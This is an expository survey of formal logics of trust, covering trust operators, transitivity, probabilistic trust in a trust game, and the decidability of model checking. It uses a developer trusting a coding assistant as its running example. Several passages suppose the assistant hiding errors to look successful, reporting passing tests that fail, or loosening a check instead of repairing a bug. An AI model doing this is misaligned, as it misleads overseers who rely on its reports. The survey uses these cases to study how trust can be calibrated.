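The models extend interpreted systems. Each agent's local state contains a list with one entry for every agent. A state s′ is *trust-accessible* from s, for i with regard to j, if i's entry for j is the same in both states and the system can reach s′ from s. T(i, j, φ) is true at s if φ is false at s and true at every other state trust-accessible from s for i with regard to j.

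TCTL therefore has the axiom T(i, j, φ) → ¬φ. The idea is that trust has done its work once its content is true. The axiom rules out trusting the assistant to *keep* the tests passing when they already pass. It also has a consequence that Drawel and colleagues call paradoxical:

T(i, j, φ) → T(i, j, ¬T(i, j, φ))

If *h* trusts the assistant to bring about φ, then φ is true at all the other accessible states, so she no longer has this trust there. Since she has it now, the absence of this trust is "not yet true" and meets the definition of what she trusts the assistant to bring about. She therefore trusts the assistant to bring about the end of that trust.

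Drawel and colleagues drop the requirement that φ is false now in their new logic, BT. This removes the paradox, but agents then trust one another to bring about tautologies, a problem that Drawel and colleagues consider less important in practice.

A more serious difficulty is that *h* can count as trusting the assistant to bring about a contradiction, as the four-state model from the beginning shows. Suppose *h*'s entry for the assistant is "high" at s1 (reported) and s3 (deployed), and "low" at the other two states. From s1, the only other accessible state is s3, so at s1 she trusts the assistant to bring about deployment. From s3 the system can't go anywhere else, so there are no other accessible states to check, and *h* trusts the assistant to bring about anything. To avoid this, a modeller would have to require every state to have another accessible state. The entries also have no fixed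 connection to *h*'s beliefs or goals, so someone still has to explain what "high" means.

### Trusted data and trusted programs

At 1:07 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported two explosions in the White House. Two minutes later, the S&P 500 had fallen by 0.95%, a loss of $136.5 billion. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) uses the case to explain how false beliefs can come from trusted data.

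In their logic, B^D_X φ means that anyone who trusts dataset D and has both dataset X and all published data believes φ. The formula [X]φ means that φ is true after someone publishes X. Every state specifies which data are *trustworthy* there, meaning that they reflect the facts. An agent who trusts D considers only states where D is trustworthy.

The assistant's report, *t*, fits the same pattern. There are three states:

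- u1, where the tests fail and the report shows a failure;
- u2, where the tests fail but the report shows a pass;
- u3, where the tests pass and the report shows a pass.

The report is trustworthy at u1 and u3, but the actual state is u2. Before *h* reads the report, she trusts it and considers u1 and u3 possible. After reading it, she considers only u3 possible and falsely believes that the tests pass. Anyone who knew the report's content in advance, as the hackers did, could have worked out what she would believe.

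Under the characteristic axiom, B^D_X(B^D_Y φ → φ), anyone who trusts a dataset believes that the beliefs it supports are true. So *h* cannot trust the report while suspecting that it misleads people who trust it.

Another axiom connects belief with publication:

[Y]B^D_X φ ↔ B^D_X∪Y [Y]φ

Under this axiom, *h* believes φ after Y is published exactly when, if she had Y beforehand, she would believe that φ will be true once Y is published. Publication therefore affects her beliefs only by giving her the data and by changing which statements are true, so a report is not more convincing simply because it is public.

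*Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (Pezlar 2026) is about trust in programs. In intuitionistic logic, a statement counts as true only if it has a proof or, more generally, a verification. Pezlar adds a one-place trust operator T with two rules. If φ has a verification, then Tφ is true. If Tφ is true and Tψ follows from assuming φ, then Tψ is true, so people can build trusted programs from other trusted programs.

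The characteristic axiom, φ → Tφ, means that anything verified is also trusted. In classical logic it would mean that every truth is trusted, which is absurd, but here it applies only to what has a verification. The converse, Tφ → φ, is not a theorem. If it were, trust would be the same as verification and could never fail.

To represent failure, Pezlar defines Tφ as φ ∨ ε, where ε is a failure such as an error message. A trusted program then either does what its specification requires or produces a failure, which a programmer can handle with a fallback. This version can't include the axiom ¬T*false*, which rules out trust in contradictions, because the axiom would make ε impossible and trust would again be the same as verification.

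### Is trust transitive?

Suppose *h* trusts the assistant, and the assistant trusts a testing service, *c*. Herzig and colleagues' definition doesn't imply that *h* trusts *c*. She may never have heard of *c*, or she may know that the assistant trusts it but think the assistant is wrong. She does trust *c* if she shares the assistant's goal and believes that the assistant is right about *c*'s abilities and intentions. This is a further belief about the assistant, because an agent that repairs code well may still choose services badly.

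Liau's logic has an optional axiom of *transferability*, B_i T_jk φ → T_ik φ. If *h* believes that the assistant trusts *c* on *p*, then she trusts *c* on *p* too. The axiom doesn't require *h* to trust the assistant, so it rules out an *h* who believes this but doesn't trust *c* on *p* because she considers the assistant gullible.

Drawel and colleagues keep direct trust as it is and add an operator PT for propagated trust. In BT, they state this postulate:

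T(i, j, T(j, k, φ)) → PT(i, k, φ)

The postulate is that if *h* trusts the assistant to bring it about that the assistant trusts *c* to bring about φ, then *h* has propagated trust in *c*, written PT(h, c, φ). This doesn't follow from the definitions. PT(h, c, φ) requires φ to be true at the end of every chain of trust-accessible states from *h* to *c*, whichever agents are in between. If a second assistant provides another chain that ends in a state where φ is false, then PT(h, c, φ) is false even if the postulate's antecedent is true. A repair would at least have to specify the intermediary.

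Pezlar's theorem TTφ → Tφ means that if it is trusted that φ is trusted, then φ is trusted. Despite its resemblance to transitivity, the theorem doesn't show that trust passes from one agent to another, because the operator T doesn't specify who trusts whom.

### Can one trust a source known to be wrong on another matter?

Suppose the assistant told *h* yesterday that the code had no formatting errors, and she has since found one. Under Herzig and colleagues' definition, she can still trust the assistant to repair a bug, because trust applies to a particular action and goal. Liau's central axiom likewise implies only that she doesn't trust the assistant on the claim about formatting.

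Complete separation is unrealistic, though, because people draw wider conclusions from errors. Dastani and colleagues therefore add topics to Liau's logic. In their example, an investor needs to know the interest rate and has found three web services. He already knows the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar, so he asks all three for it. He then trusts the services that answer correctly to provide other financial information, including the interest rate. In their formalization, trusting a service on any one rate implies trusting it on all of them, so a single wrong answer ends his trust in that service on every rate. He checks the answers against his own beliefs, so if he is wrong about the exchange rate, he will reject an accurate service and trust one that makes the same mistake.

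Li and colleagues let trust depend on other information. The public might trust an epidemiologist unconditionally on vaccines, but trust her on the economic effects of lockdowns only if she has also published on them in economics journals. Similarly, *h* could trust the assistant's claims about formatting only when they come with the code checker's full output.

In Jiang and colleagues' logic, *h* can trust one piece of data and not another, even if both come from the same source. But if she keeps trusting a report that she knows is wrong, no possible states are left and her beliefs become inconsistent. She has to change what she trusts, but Jiang and colleagues leave open how.

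Pezlar's logic has the opposite problem. If a failure ε has occurred, φ ∨ ε is true for every φ, so every statement counts as trusted. Pezlar describes trust that rests on a failure as ill-founded, but the operator doesn't distinguish it from trust that rests on a verification.

How far distrust should spread depends on why the source was wrong. If the assistant doesn't understand the formatting rules, *h* has little reason to doubt its test reports. If it hid the error to appear successful, she has reason to doubt its reports on any topic. Separating trust by topic therefore suits the first case better than the second. Herzig and colleagues' definition at least lets her record the difference, because a misunderstanding affects her beliefs about the assistant's abilities, while concealment affects her beliefs about its intentions.

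### Does trust require a goal?

Castelfranchi and Falcone include the truster's goal in their definition of trust to distinguish trust from prediction. Suppose *h* expects the assistant to add a blank line at the end of every file and doesn't care whether it does. She predicts its behaviour, but it would be odd to say she trusts it to add the line.

The goal conjunct in Herzig and colleagues' definition is meant to exclude this case, but it doesn't if their goal operator satisfies Cohen and Levesque's realism condition. *h* believes that the assistant can add the line and intends to. According to Herzig and colleagues, ability and intention together imply that an agent will act, or at least try to. Setting aside failed attempts, *h* therefore believes that the line will appear. By realism, anything she believes about the future is also one of her goals, just as the office's closing time was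 for the assistant. All four conjuncts are then true, and the goal conjunct adds nothing to the other three. A goal operator like Rao and Georgeff's, which doesn't turn beliefs into goals, would avoid the problem.

The logics with a basic trust operator don't mention goals. This is reasonable for Liau's logic, since people can believe a source about things that don't affect them. To describe the same kind of trust with Herzig and colleagues' definition, a modeller can treat reporting as the action and finding out whether *p* is true as the goal. They write such a goal as Goal_h ◇(B_h p ∨ B_h ¬p), and acknowledge that this is only loosely a goal to "know". A false report also satisfies this goal if *h* believes it, so the goal should be K_h p ∨ K_h ¬p, which *h* can achieve only by finding out the truth.

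## How can trust be given a number and computed?

Herzig and colleagues' definition makes trust all or nothing, but people usually treat it as a matter of degree. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) defines it as a weighted average of the probability that the task will succeed. The average covers every history that fits what the truster has seen, including histories that differ only in what the trustee wants, and weights each one by how likely the truster thinks it is.

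Their logic, PRTL* ("probabilistic rational temporal logic"), adds operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and trust to a probabilistic temporal logic. It separates competence trust from disposition trust, as Castelfranchi and Falcone do.

### A game about trust

The running example is a two-player game in which Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the combined $15 into $40, and then either splits it equally or keeps it all.

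| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | $20 each | Alice $0, Bob $40 |
| Alice withholds | Alice $10, Bob $5 | Alice $10, Bob $5 |

If Bob cares only about money, he will keep the $40. If Alice expects this, she will withhold, and together they will end up with $15 instead of $40. In experiments, though, most people are willing to invest, as Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) note in an earlier paper with the same title. One explanation, from the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers, is that Bob also values Alice's trust. If gaining it is worth $5 to him and losing it costs him $20, then sharing is worth $25 to him and keeping the $40 is worth only $20. PRTL* instead lets Bob's choice depend on what he believes about Alice, without needing to put a price on trust.

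The underlying model is a *stochastic multiplayer game*. It has finite sets of agents, states and actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once every agent has chosen an action. The agents act simultaneously, but turn-based games also fit, because a waiting player can take a "silent" action that does nothing.

### Adding minds to the game

Huang and colleagues add each agent's mental state to the states of the game. A mental state consists of a set of goals and one intention. Goals are broad attitudes, such as a taste for risk, and they need not be consistent with one another. The intention is the strategy the agent is currently following.

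Alice's goal is either *active* or *passive*. She invests with probability 0.9 if it is active and 0.3 if it is passive. Bob is either an *investor*, who wants long-term profits, or an *opportunist*, who wants the money now. His intention is either to share or to keep.

Some transitions in this model change the outside world and others change an agent's mental state. In one round of the game, Alice acquires a goal, Bob acquires a goal, Alice invests or withholds, Bob forms an intention, and Bob acts on it. Each player sees the other's actions but not the other's goals or intention, so the game is partially observable. Agents have perfect recall and know how many steps have passed.

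An intention is *legal* if the agent could adopt it in the current state. It is *possible* if the agent has some chance of adopting it, given the history so far. Every possible intention is legal, but some legal intentions aren't possible. After Alice invests, sharing and keeping are both legal for Bob, but if he is an opportunist, only keeping is possible. An honest repair might be legal but not possible for a coding assistant that always takes shortcuts.

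In PRTL*, C_j φ means that agent j has a legal intention that would make φ true, and I_j φ means that φ is true whichever of its possible intentions j adopts. I_j φ does not express intention in Cohen and Levesque's sense, because it also holds when φ is true whatever j does. Similarly, G_j φ means that φ is true whichever of its possible goals j adopts, not that j wants φ.

### What the players assume about each other

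Each agent has *preference functions*, which give probabilities for the other agents' goals and intentions. The name is unfortunate, because the functions describe what an agent expects of others and not what it would prefer. Huang and colleagues suggest that they could reflect past experience, personal preferences and social norms, and that an agent with no information could treat all the options as equally likely. In the example:

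- Bob thinks that Alice is active with probability 2/3 and passive with probability 1/3.
- Alice thinks that Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist.
- Alice expects an investor to share with probability 3/4, and an opportunist never to share.

These assumptions can be wrong. An investor is in fact certain to share after Alice invests, for reasons that depend on Bob's beliefs.

The players can therefore disagree about the probability that both will end up with $20. Before either has acted, an active Alice calculates it as 0.9 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 27/80, or about 0.34. A Bob who is an investor knows that he will share if she invests, so he calculates it as the probability that she invests, 1/3 × 0.3 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.7.

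The agents can disagree only about each other's minds, because they all use the same transition function and the same prior over initial states. If the assistant's repairs work 60% of the time in the model, *h* can't believe that they work 90% of the time. This is a serious limitation for studying overtrust. A modeller could get around it by treating skill as part of the assistant's mental state, with "skilled" and "unskilled" as two of its goals.

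### How an investment changes Bob's mind

An agent's belief in PRTL* is a probability distribution over the histories that fit everything it has observed. The agent starts from its preference functions and the transition probabilities, and updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. When Alice invests, Bob has two histories to consider:

| Alice's goal | Bob's prior | Probability that she invests | Prior × probability | Bob's new belief |
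|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7 |
| Active | 2/3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7 |

Bob's next action depends on *guard functions*, which attach a condition to each intention. If he is an investor, he adopts the intention to share when B_Bob>0.7(active), meaning that he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active, and the intention to keep otherwise. If he is an opportunist, he always keeps. Alice's investment raises his belief that she is active from 2/3, which is below the threshold, to 6/7 (about 0.86), which persuades an investor to share. The same update would have put his belief above the threshold for any prior above 7/16.

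The paper's worked examples contain misprints that affect this result. One example gives Bob's initial belief that Alice is passive as 1/2 instead of 1/3. Another swaps the 1/3 and the 2/3, then leaves Bob's belief unchanged when Alice invests. With the swapped prior, the correct update would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, and Bob would keep the money.

An intention strategy has to cover every history, so writing one by hand is easy for a single round but impractical for a repeated game. A guard function, by contrast, stays the same however long the game lasts. Suppose Alice's goal never changes. Bob's odds that she is active triple each time she invests (0.9 / 0.3) and fall to a seventh each time she withholds (0.1 / 0.7). They start at 2 to 1 and rise to 6 to 1 after one investment. If she then withholds, they drop to 6 to 7, lower than where they began.

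A guard may refer only to the agent's own beliefs and trust, so that the agent has the information to evaluate it. These can include beliefs about another agent's trust. For example, this formula means that Bob believes, with probability at least 0.7, that Alice's disposition trust in his sharing is at least 1/2:

B_Bob≥0.7(DT_Alice,Bob≥0.5(◇share))

It is true after Alice invests, because her disposition trust is exactly 1/2 whether she is active or passive.

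### Three answers to one question

Suppose an active Alice has just invested and wonders whether Bob will share. PRTL* has three operators, each of which gives her a different number. Each operator averages a probability over the histories that the truster i considers, weighted by i's beliefs. The operators differ in their assumptions about the intention of the trustee j.

| Operator | Probability that it averages |
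|---|---|
| Competence trust, CT_ij≥q(ψ) | the probability of ψ if j adopts the *best* of its legal intentions |
| Disposition trust, DT_ij≥q(ψ) | the probability of ψ if j adopts the *worst* of its possible intentions |
| Belief, B_i≥q(ψ) | the probability of ψ if everyone keeps their current intentions |

"Best" and "worst" mean most and least favourable to ψ, and each formula is true if the average is at least q. Here, ψ is that Bob's next action is to share:

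| Bob's goal | Alice's belief | Best legal intention | Worst possible intention | What Alice expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | competence trust = 1 | disposition trust = 1/2 | belief = 3/8 |

Competence trust is 1 because Bob is able to share regardless of his goal. Disposition trust is 1/2 because he would share only if he were an investor. The paper swaps the investor and the opportunist at this step, which doesn't change the average because Alice thinks they are equally likely.

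Her belief is 3/8 because she expects an investor to share only three times in four. It also applies one step later than the two kinds of trust, after Bob has formed an intention that she can't see. She then gives probability 3/8 to Bob being an investor who intends to share, 1/8 to his being an investor who intends to keep, and 1/2 to his being an opportunist who intends to keep.

If Alice knew Bob's rule, her belief would rise to 1/2. PRTL* allows for this by letting one agent attribute guard functions to another and use them to revise its own preference functions. Alice would work out that an investor's guard for sharing is satisfied and his guard for keeping isn't. Her expectation that an investor shares would become (3/4 × 1) / (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0) = 1.

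The choice of number can change a decision. If Alice wanted the most money on average, she would compare the $10 she gets by withholding with $20 times the probability that Bob shares. Investing is worth $20 by her competence trust, $10 by her disposition trust and $7.50 by her belief. Only the last figure is based on what she herself expects Bob to do, and because it is less than $10, she would withhold.

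Separate numbers also distinguish the two developers who each gave the assistant a 60% chance of repairing a bug. Suppose a modeller represents each developer's beliefs in a separate model. The developer who doubts the assistant's skill is sure that it will attempt the repair, but thinks such repairs work 60% of the time. Her competence trust and disposition trust are both 0.6. The developer who worries about shortcuts thinks that a real repair would always work, but that there is a 40% chance the assistant will loosen a check instead. Her competence trust is 1 and her disposition trust is 0.6.

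Disposition trust therefore reflects doubts about skill as well as willingness. The developer who doubts the assistant's skill but not its willingness still has a disposition trust of only 0.6. Disposition trust can never be higher than competence trust, because every possible intention is also legal.

### Two traps in the definitions

Reversing the inequality to ≤ or < also changes which intention is used. Competence trust then depends on the trustee's *worst* legal intention, and disposition trust depends on the *best* possible one. CT_Alice,Bob≥1(ψ) and CT_Alice,Bob≤0(ψ) are therefore both true, because Bob can make sure that he shares and can also make sure that he doesn't. So CT≤0 does not mean "Alice has no trust in Bob's competence".

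The definitions above also assume, for simplicity, that an agent's mental state determines how it acts. In Huang and colleagues' strict version, the mental state determines a single action. Alice acts at random, which violates the strict version, but the calculations still work because her goal fixes the probabilities of her actions.

Without this assumption, PRTL* replaces the probability of ψ with the highest probability that the truster can guarantee, however everyone else, including the trustee, acts. Taken literally, this makes Alice's competence trust 0, since Bob could keep the money even after adopting the intention to share. To avoid this, a modeller would have to make Bob's intention limit the actions available to him.

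### Needing someone

PRTL* also has operators for two forms of dependence that Castelfranchi and Falcone describe. An agent strongly depends on another if it needs the other's help, and weakly depends on it if it is merely better off relying on it. Huang and colleagues define strong dependence as:

(¬B_i≥q(ψ) ∧ CT_ij≥q(ψ)) ∨ (B_i≥q(ψ) ∧ ¬CT_ij≥q(ψ))

The part before ∨ means that ψ isn't currently likely enough, but j could make it likely enough. With a threshold of 0.6, Alice depends on Bob in this sense, because her belief that he will share is only 3/8 and her competence trust is 1. Huang and Kwiatkowska had used disposition trust instead. Alice would not depend on Bob by that definition, since her disposition trust is only 1/2. The later definition seems better, because she needs Bob's cooperation whether or not he is willing to give it.

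The part after ∨ is meant to cover the case where ψ is likely enough unless j interferes. For example, *h* may have a working program that the assistant could delete. But competence trust with ≥ depends on j's best legal intention. If j may legally keep its current intention, the best one is at least as good, so the part after ∨ can never be true when ψ is an ordinary temporal formula. Replacing ¬CT_ij≥q(ψ) with CT_ij<q(ψ) would fix the definition, because competence trust with < depends on j's worst legal intention.

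Weak dependence compares the average probability of ψ given the intentions that i expects j to adopt with the average probability of ψ if i adopts the best of its own legal intentions. If the first is at least as high, i does at least as well by relying on j. Neither operator describes reliance itself, since people can need help and not use it.

### Trust that depends on facts the truster can't see

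Disposition trust uses the intentions that are really possible for the trustee. Suppose Bob secretly raises his threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. His belief of 6/7 is no longer enough, so he will keep the money even if he is an investor. Alice's disposition trust falls from 1/2 to 0, although she has seen nothing new and her belief is still 3/8. Similarly, *h*'s disposition trust in a coding assistant could fall sharply as soon as the vendor changed the assistant's behaviour, before she had used the new version or heard of it.

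This fits badly with the idea that trust is an attitude. Alice can be wrong about Bob's goal, but given his goal and the history, her disposition trust is automatically correct about what he might intend.

Disposition trust also ignores how likely each possible intention is. Suppose an investor's guards made him share with probability 6/7, equal to his belief that Alice is active. Keeping would also be possible, and because it is the worst possible intention, Alice's disposition trust would again be 0. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give agents only one possible intention at a time, or close to it.

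Huang and colleagues also discuss replacing the trustee's possible intentions with the truster's preference function and averaging over all the intentions in it. Alice's disposition trust would then be 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8, the same as her later belief, and would no longer change when Bob secretly changes his mind. They concede that this might be more natural, but they keep the simpler definition, partly because an agent's beliefs about another agent's trust would otherwise require preferences about preferences.

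The alternative would also break an equivalence proved for trusters who can see everything, including other agents' minds. For such a truster, belief is the same as the actual probability, and disposition trust in ψ means that ψ is probable enough whichever possible intention the trustee adopts. Losing this equivalence seems acceptable when the aim is to describe people who misjudge a system, since their difficulty is that they can't see everything.

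### Minds that stay as they are

PRTL* also assumes that mental states stay fixed while one evaluates a probability, belief or trust formula. In a trust formula, the trustee adopts one intention and then keeps it. Agents still observe the world, so their beliefs can change, but they don't form new intentions in response. Fixing mental states makes the model an ordinary stochastic game, which standard methods can analyse.

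This assumption does no harm in a single round, because Bob acts as soon as he forms an intention, but it matters more in a repeated game. Suppose Bob is an investor who now believes with probability 6/7 that Alice is active, and she wants to know whether he will share every time she invests in the next ten rounds. With his intention fixed, the answer is yes. But if she withholds twice and then invests, his belief that she is active will have fallen to 18/67 (about 0.27), and his guard will make him keep the money.

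Similarly, a coding assistant that now intends an honest repair might switch to loosening a check after three failed attempts. If *h* asks whether the assistant will eventually repair the program, a formula that holds its present intention fixed leaves out this risk.

There are two partial remedies. An operator such as I_j can be placed in a formula to allow for a change of mind at that point, but whoever writes the formula has to decide where the change might happen. Alternatively, the modeller could build the condition into the intention, so that Bob intends to share for as long as he is confident about Alice. This would give the correct answer but leave little use for the guard functions.

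### Where would the numbers come from?

Huang and colleagues chose the numbers in the trust game to illustrate the logic. To model a real *h*, someone would have to estimate what she assumes about the assistant's goals, how she expects it to act on each goal, and how confident she must be before she relies on it. Changing one of these numbers can reverse a decision, as in the example with the swapped prior.

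One option is to ask her. Huang and colleagues also mention "trust sensors", and cite research that estimates people's trust in machines from brain activity and skin response. A third option is to infer the numbers from what people do, and experimenters have long used games like Alice and Bob's for this. Hula et al. (2020) fitted a model to the choices of 784 people aged 14 to 25 in a multi-round game, and found that investment differed with age, sex, socio-economic status and IQ. A single set of preference functions for "the user" would therefore describe many users poorly.

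Those players were dealing with strangers, and people may not treat a machine the same way. *AI与人谁更可信?* ("Who is more trustworthy, AI or people?") reports an experiment in which 148 people each played 20 rounds with each of six trustees, some human and some AI. It uses a reinforcement-learning model to study how trust develops from round to round, which is closer to what a modeller of *h* would need than a single measurement.

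Inferring beliefs from choices is difficult, however. Suppose a check takes *h* ten minutes, and she would lose a hundred minutes to an undetected failure. If she cares only about time, she will check whenever she thinks a failure is more than 10% likely. An observer who sees her check can't tell whether she puts the risk at 11% or 90%.

Alice may also have motives unrelated to risk. *Trust Versus Rationality* argues that people treat trust decisions more as a matter of morality, etiquette and social obligation than of gain and loss, and may not consciously understand why they trust. If Alice invests because refusing would be rude, her investment reveals little about what she expects from Bob. People may not feel these obligations towards software, so numbers from games between people may not apply to trust in software.

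Researchers can control the conditions more tightly when the truster is an AI agent. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures how often agents pay a coin to check a partner's answer in a series of puzzles, where accepting a wrong answer can be fatal. It compares each model with the same model without memory of earlier games, so that a general reluctance to pay doesn't count as trust. Agents checked a reliably correct partner far less often than one with no history, but a single early failure largely prevented this drop in checking. A modeller could choose preference functions that reproduce this pattern. But the paper measures behaviour, and turning a checking rate into a probability requires assumptions about how the agents weigh a coin against a fatal mistake.

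### Is there a tool?

No published model checker for PRTL* appears to exist. In 2017, Huang and Kwiatkowska left building one to future work. In 2019, Huang and colleagues called it the natural next step and planned to start with formulas that cover only a limited number of future steps.

Olejnik later developed a different framework in his Oxford thesis, *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*. Its agents choose actions that tend to increase their utility, rather than following guard functions. Utility can include emotions such as guilt as well as money, and the agents can be anything from random to almost perfectly rational. In an experiment where people played the trust game against a bot, the framework predicted the people's behaviour as well as the best existing methods, and sometimes better.

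This framework comes with software. The documentation for *webppl cognitive agents* describes a library that simulates such agents and uses data to infer characteristics such as how much they care about each goal and how far ahead they look. The library could help estimate the numbers, but it doesn't check whether a PRTL* formula is true. *MV-Checker* verifies systems with trust and commitments, but its logic uses more than two truth values to handle uncertain and inconsistent information, so it wouldn't compute Alice's 3/8 either.

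Part of the obstacle is that no algorithm can decide every PRTL* formula. But in a game as short as Alice and Bob's, each operator is a weighted average over a few histories, which a spreadsheet can compute.

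## Which of these properties can a computer decide?

A spreadsheet can compute Alice's trust in Bob because their game lasts only one round. A requirement such as "*h* never overtrusts the assistant" covers an unlimited number of rounds, and whether a computer can check it depends mainly on what the agents remember, what they can see, and whether the logic uses probabilities to measure belief.

Three terms describe most of the results:

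- A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.
- An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube.
- A problem is *PSPACE-complete* if it is among the hardest that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time.

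Ordinary temporal logic provides a baseline. Checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, while checking an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete. These are worst-case results, and many particular models are easier to check.

### Memory, hidden states and nesting

To evaluate what an agent with perfect recall knows, a model checker has to track the set of states that fit everything the agent has seen. The four states after the assistant's report have 15 non-empty subsets, so *h*'s information can take up to 15 forms. With 20 states, the limit is more than a million.

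Nested knowledge is much harder to check. To evaluate K_h K_a p, the checker must track which pairs *h* considers possible, where each pair consists of a state and the set of states *a* considers possible. Each of the four states belongs to eight subsets, so there are 32 pairs and 2³² − 1 non-empty sets of pairs, or about 4.3 billion. Another level of nesting adds another exponential.

*On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) establishes the exact complexity of model checking for each fixed level of alternation between knowledge operators, a question that had been open for 20 years. The number of exponentials grows with the formula, so no fixed number is enough for the whole logic, which makes the problem *nonelementary*. It is still decidable, but Huang and Luo (2013) note in *A logic of Probabilistic Knowledge and Strategy* that it is undecidable with common knowledge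 and perfect recall.

Only nesting between different agents has this effect. If no formula describes what one agent knows about another's knowledge, checking knowledge and linear time with perfect recall is PSPACE-complete. Bollig and colleagues show that adding operators for the past makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete, even with one agent and one knowledge operator, so the checker may need exponential memory. Suppose two histories look the same to *h* and end in the same state, but a fault occurred in only one of them. A checker that records only the current state can't determine whether "a fault has occurred" is true, so it must also record the relevant facts about the past.

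The time needed to check a system also depends on what the specification requires. Cohen and Lomuscio show in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* that checking takes time polynomial in the size of the system for positive specifications, which require agents to know things, and exponential for negative ones, which require them not to. To refute "*h* knows that the tests fail", a checker needs only one other run that looks the same to her and in which the tests pass. To confirm that she never finds out a secret, it has to find, for every history she might observe, a run that looks the same to her and in which the secret is false.

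Agents without memory are easier to check. If an agent knows only what its current observation reveals, checking properties that combine knowledge and linear time is PSPACE-complete, the same as for LTL alone. But an *h* modelled this way forgets every false report as soon as she reads the next report.

### Why probability makes the problem undecidable

A finite system has finitely many sets of states, so a checker that tracks these sets must eventually repeat one, but a checker that tracks probabilities may never repeat a value. Suppose Alice and Bob play many rounds, Alice's goal never changes, and Bob sees only whether she invests or withholds.

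| Rounds played | Histories Bob may have seen | Different beliefs he may hold | Sets of goals he considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 1 |

He always considers both goals possible. After *m* investments and *n* refusals, his odds that she is active are 2 × 3ᵐ / 7ⁿ. Each pair of totals gives different odds, so his belief never returns to an earlier value. If her goal could change between rounds, the order of her actions would also matter, and each history could give him a different belief.

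Some questions about this game are still easy to answer. For example, Bob's belief can exceed 0.99, because four investments in a row bring his odds to 162 to 1. Undecidability means only that no single procedure can answer such questions for every model.

Huang and colleagues prove that PRTL* is undecidable by reduction, showing that a PRTL* model checker could be used to solve a problem known to be undecidable. That problem concerns *probabilistic automata*, machines that read a word letter by letter and move at random between a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton and threshold ε, whether some word leaves the automaton in an accepting state with probability at least ε.

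The reduction turns the automaton into a system with one agent:

1. Each state of the system consists of a letter and a state of the automaton.
2. At every step, the system picks a letter at random, then moves the automaton as that letter prescribes.
3. The agent sees the letters but not the automaton's state.

After a given word, the agent's belief that the automaton is in an accepting state equals the probability that the word leads there. So E◇B≥ε(accepting) is true if and only if some word leads to an accepting state with probability at least ε. A program that could check this formula for every system would therefore solve the automaton problem.

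The formula contains one belief operator and no trust, goals or intentions, and the guard functions permit everything. So the difficulty comes from PRTL*'s notion of belief, and removing the trust operators would not eliminate it. Guards that depend on beliefs cause a further problem. Huang and colleagues add a second copy of the system, which the agent enters only when its belief reaches ε. No algorithm can decide in general whether this ever happens, so which intentions an agent will adopt is also undecidable.

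*Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2016) also finds undecidable cases for agents that remember nothing except the time, so this result does not always depend on perfect recall.

When agents have no memory, however, Huang and Luo show that checking a branching-time logic of probabilistic knowledge is P-complete, so an algorithm can do it in polynomial time. If temporal operators can be combined freely, checking takes doubly exponential time but is still decidable. In both cases, a modeller has to fix in advance how likely each agent considers the states it can't tell apart. The logic can therefore describe a person's uncertainty, but not how they learn from experience. For example, Bob's belief would be the same after Alice's tenth investment as after her first.

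### Three fragments of PRTL*

Huang and colleagues identify three restricted versions of PRTL* that a computer can decide.

**BPRTL\*** covers a bounded number of steps. It forbids □ and U, and therefore ◇, and sets a fixed limit on how deeply belief and trust operators can nest. Each ○ must directly follow a path quantifier or a probability operator. The algorithm adds every agent's past observations to the state so that it can evaluate beliefs without looking back at earlier steps. The algorithm takes exponential time. The problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, but its exact complexity is unknown.

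This fragment keeps most of PRTL*'s distinctive features, including multiple agents, beliefs about another agent's trust, and guard functions. It can express Alice's question about Bob's next action if she writes it as A○share, which means the same here because Bob's intention determines what he does. A modeller can also require *h*'s disposition trust to stay above 0.5 for the next five reports, but cannot require it to stay there forever.

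**PRTL₁\*** allows □ and U and is PSPACE-complete, but it forbids non-trivial guard functions, nested belief or trust, belief or trust inside a probability operator, and formulas about more than one truster. The number of belief and trust operators must also stay below a fixed limit. A formula can still require *h*'s competence trust to stay above 0.9 until deployment.

The system must also meet a condition. On any one path, each belief or trust formula must have the same truth value whenever the truster considers the same set of states possible. The repeated trust game violates this condition. Bob assigns probability 6/7 to Alice being active after her first investment, but 18/67 if she then withholds twice and invests again. Both times she has just invested and he considers both goals possible, but "Bob believes with probability above 0.7 that she is active" is true the first time and false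 the second. The condition therefore excludes many cases where trust changes gradually with experience, which are the cases that matter most for calibration.

**PQRTL₁\*** takes only polynomial time, but it allows little more than one form of requirement:

□(ψ → P≥q(◇B_h≥1(ψ)))

In words, whenever ψ is true, *h* eventually becomes certain of it with probability at least q. Competence trust or disposition trust can replace belief, also with threshold 1, and another comparison can replace ≥q. The fact ψ must stay true once it is true and may not mention belief or trust. "A faulty version has gone live" would qualify. The method doesn't handle guard functions. Evidence that only makes a fact more or less likely, like Alice's investments, never produces certainty.

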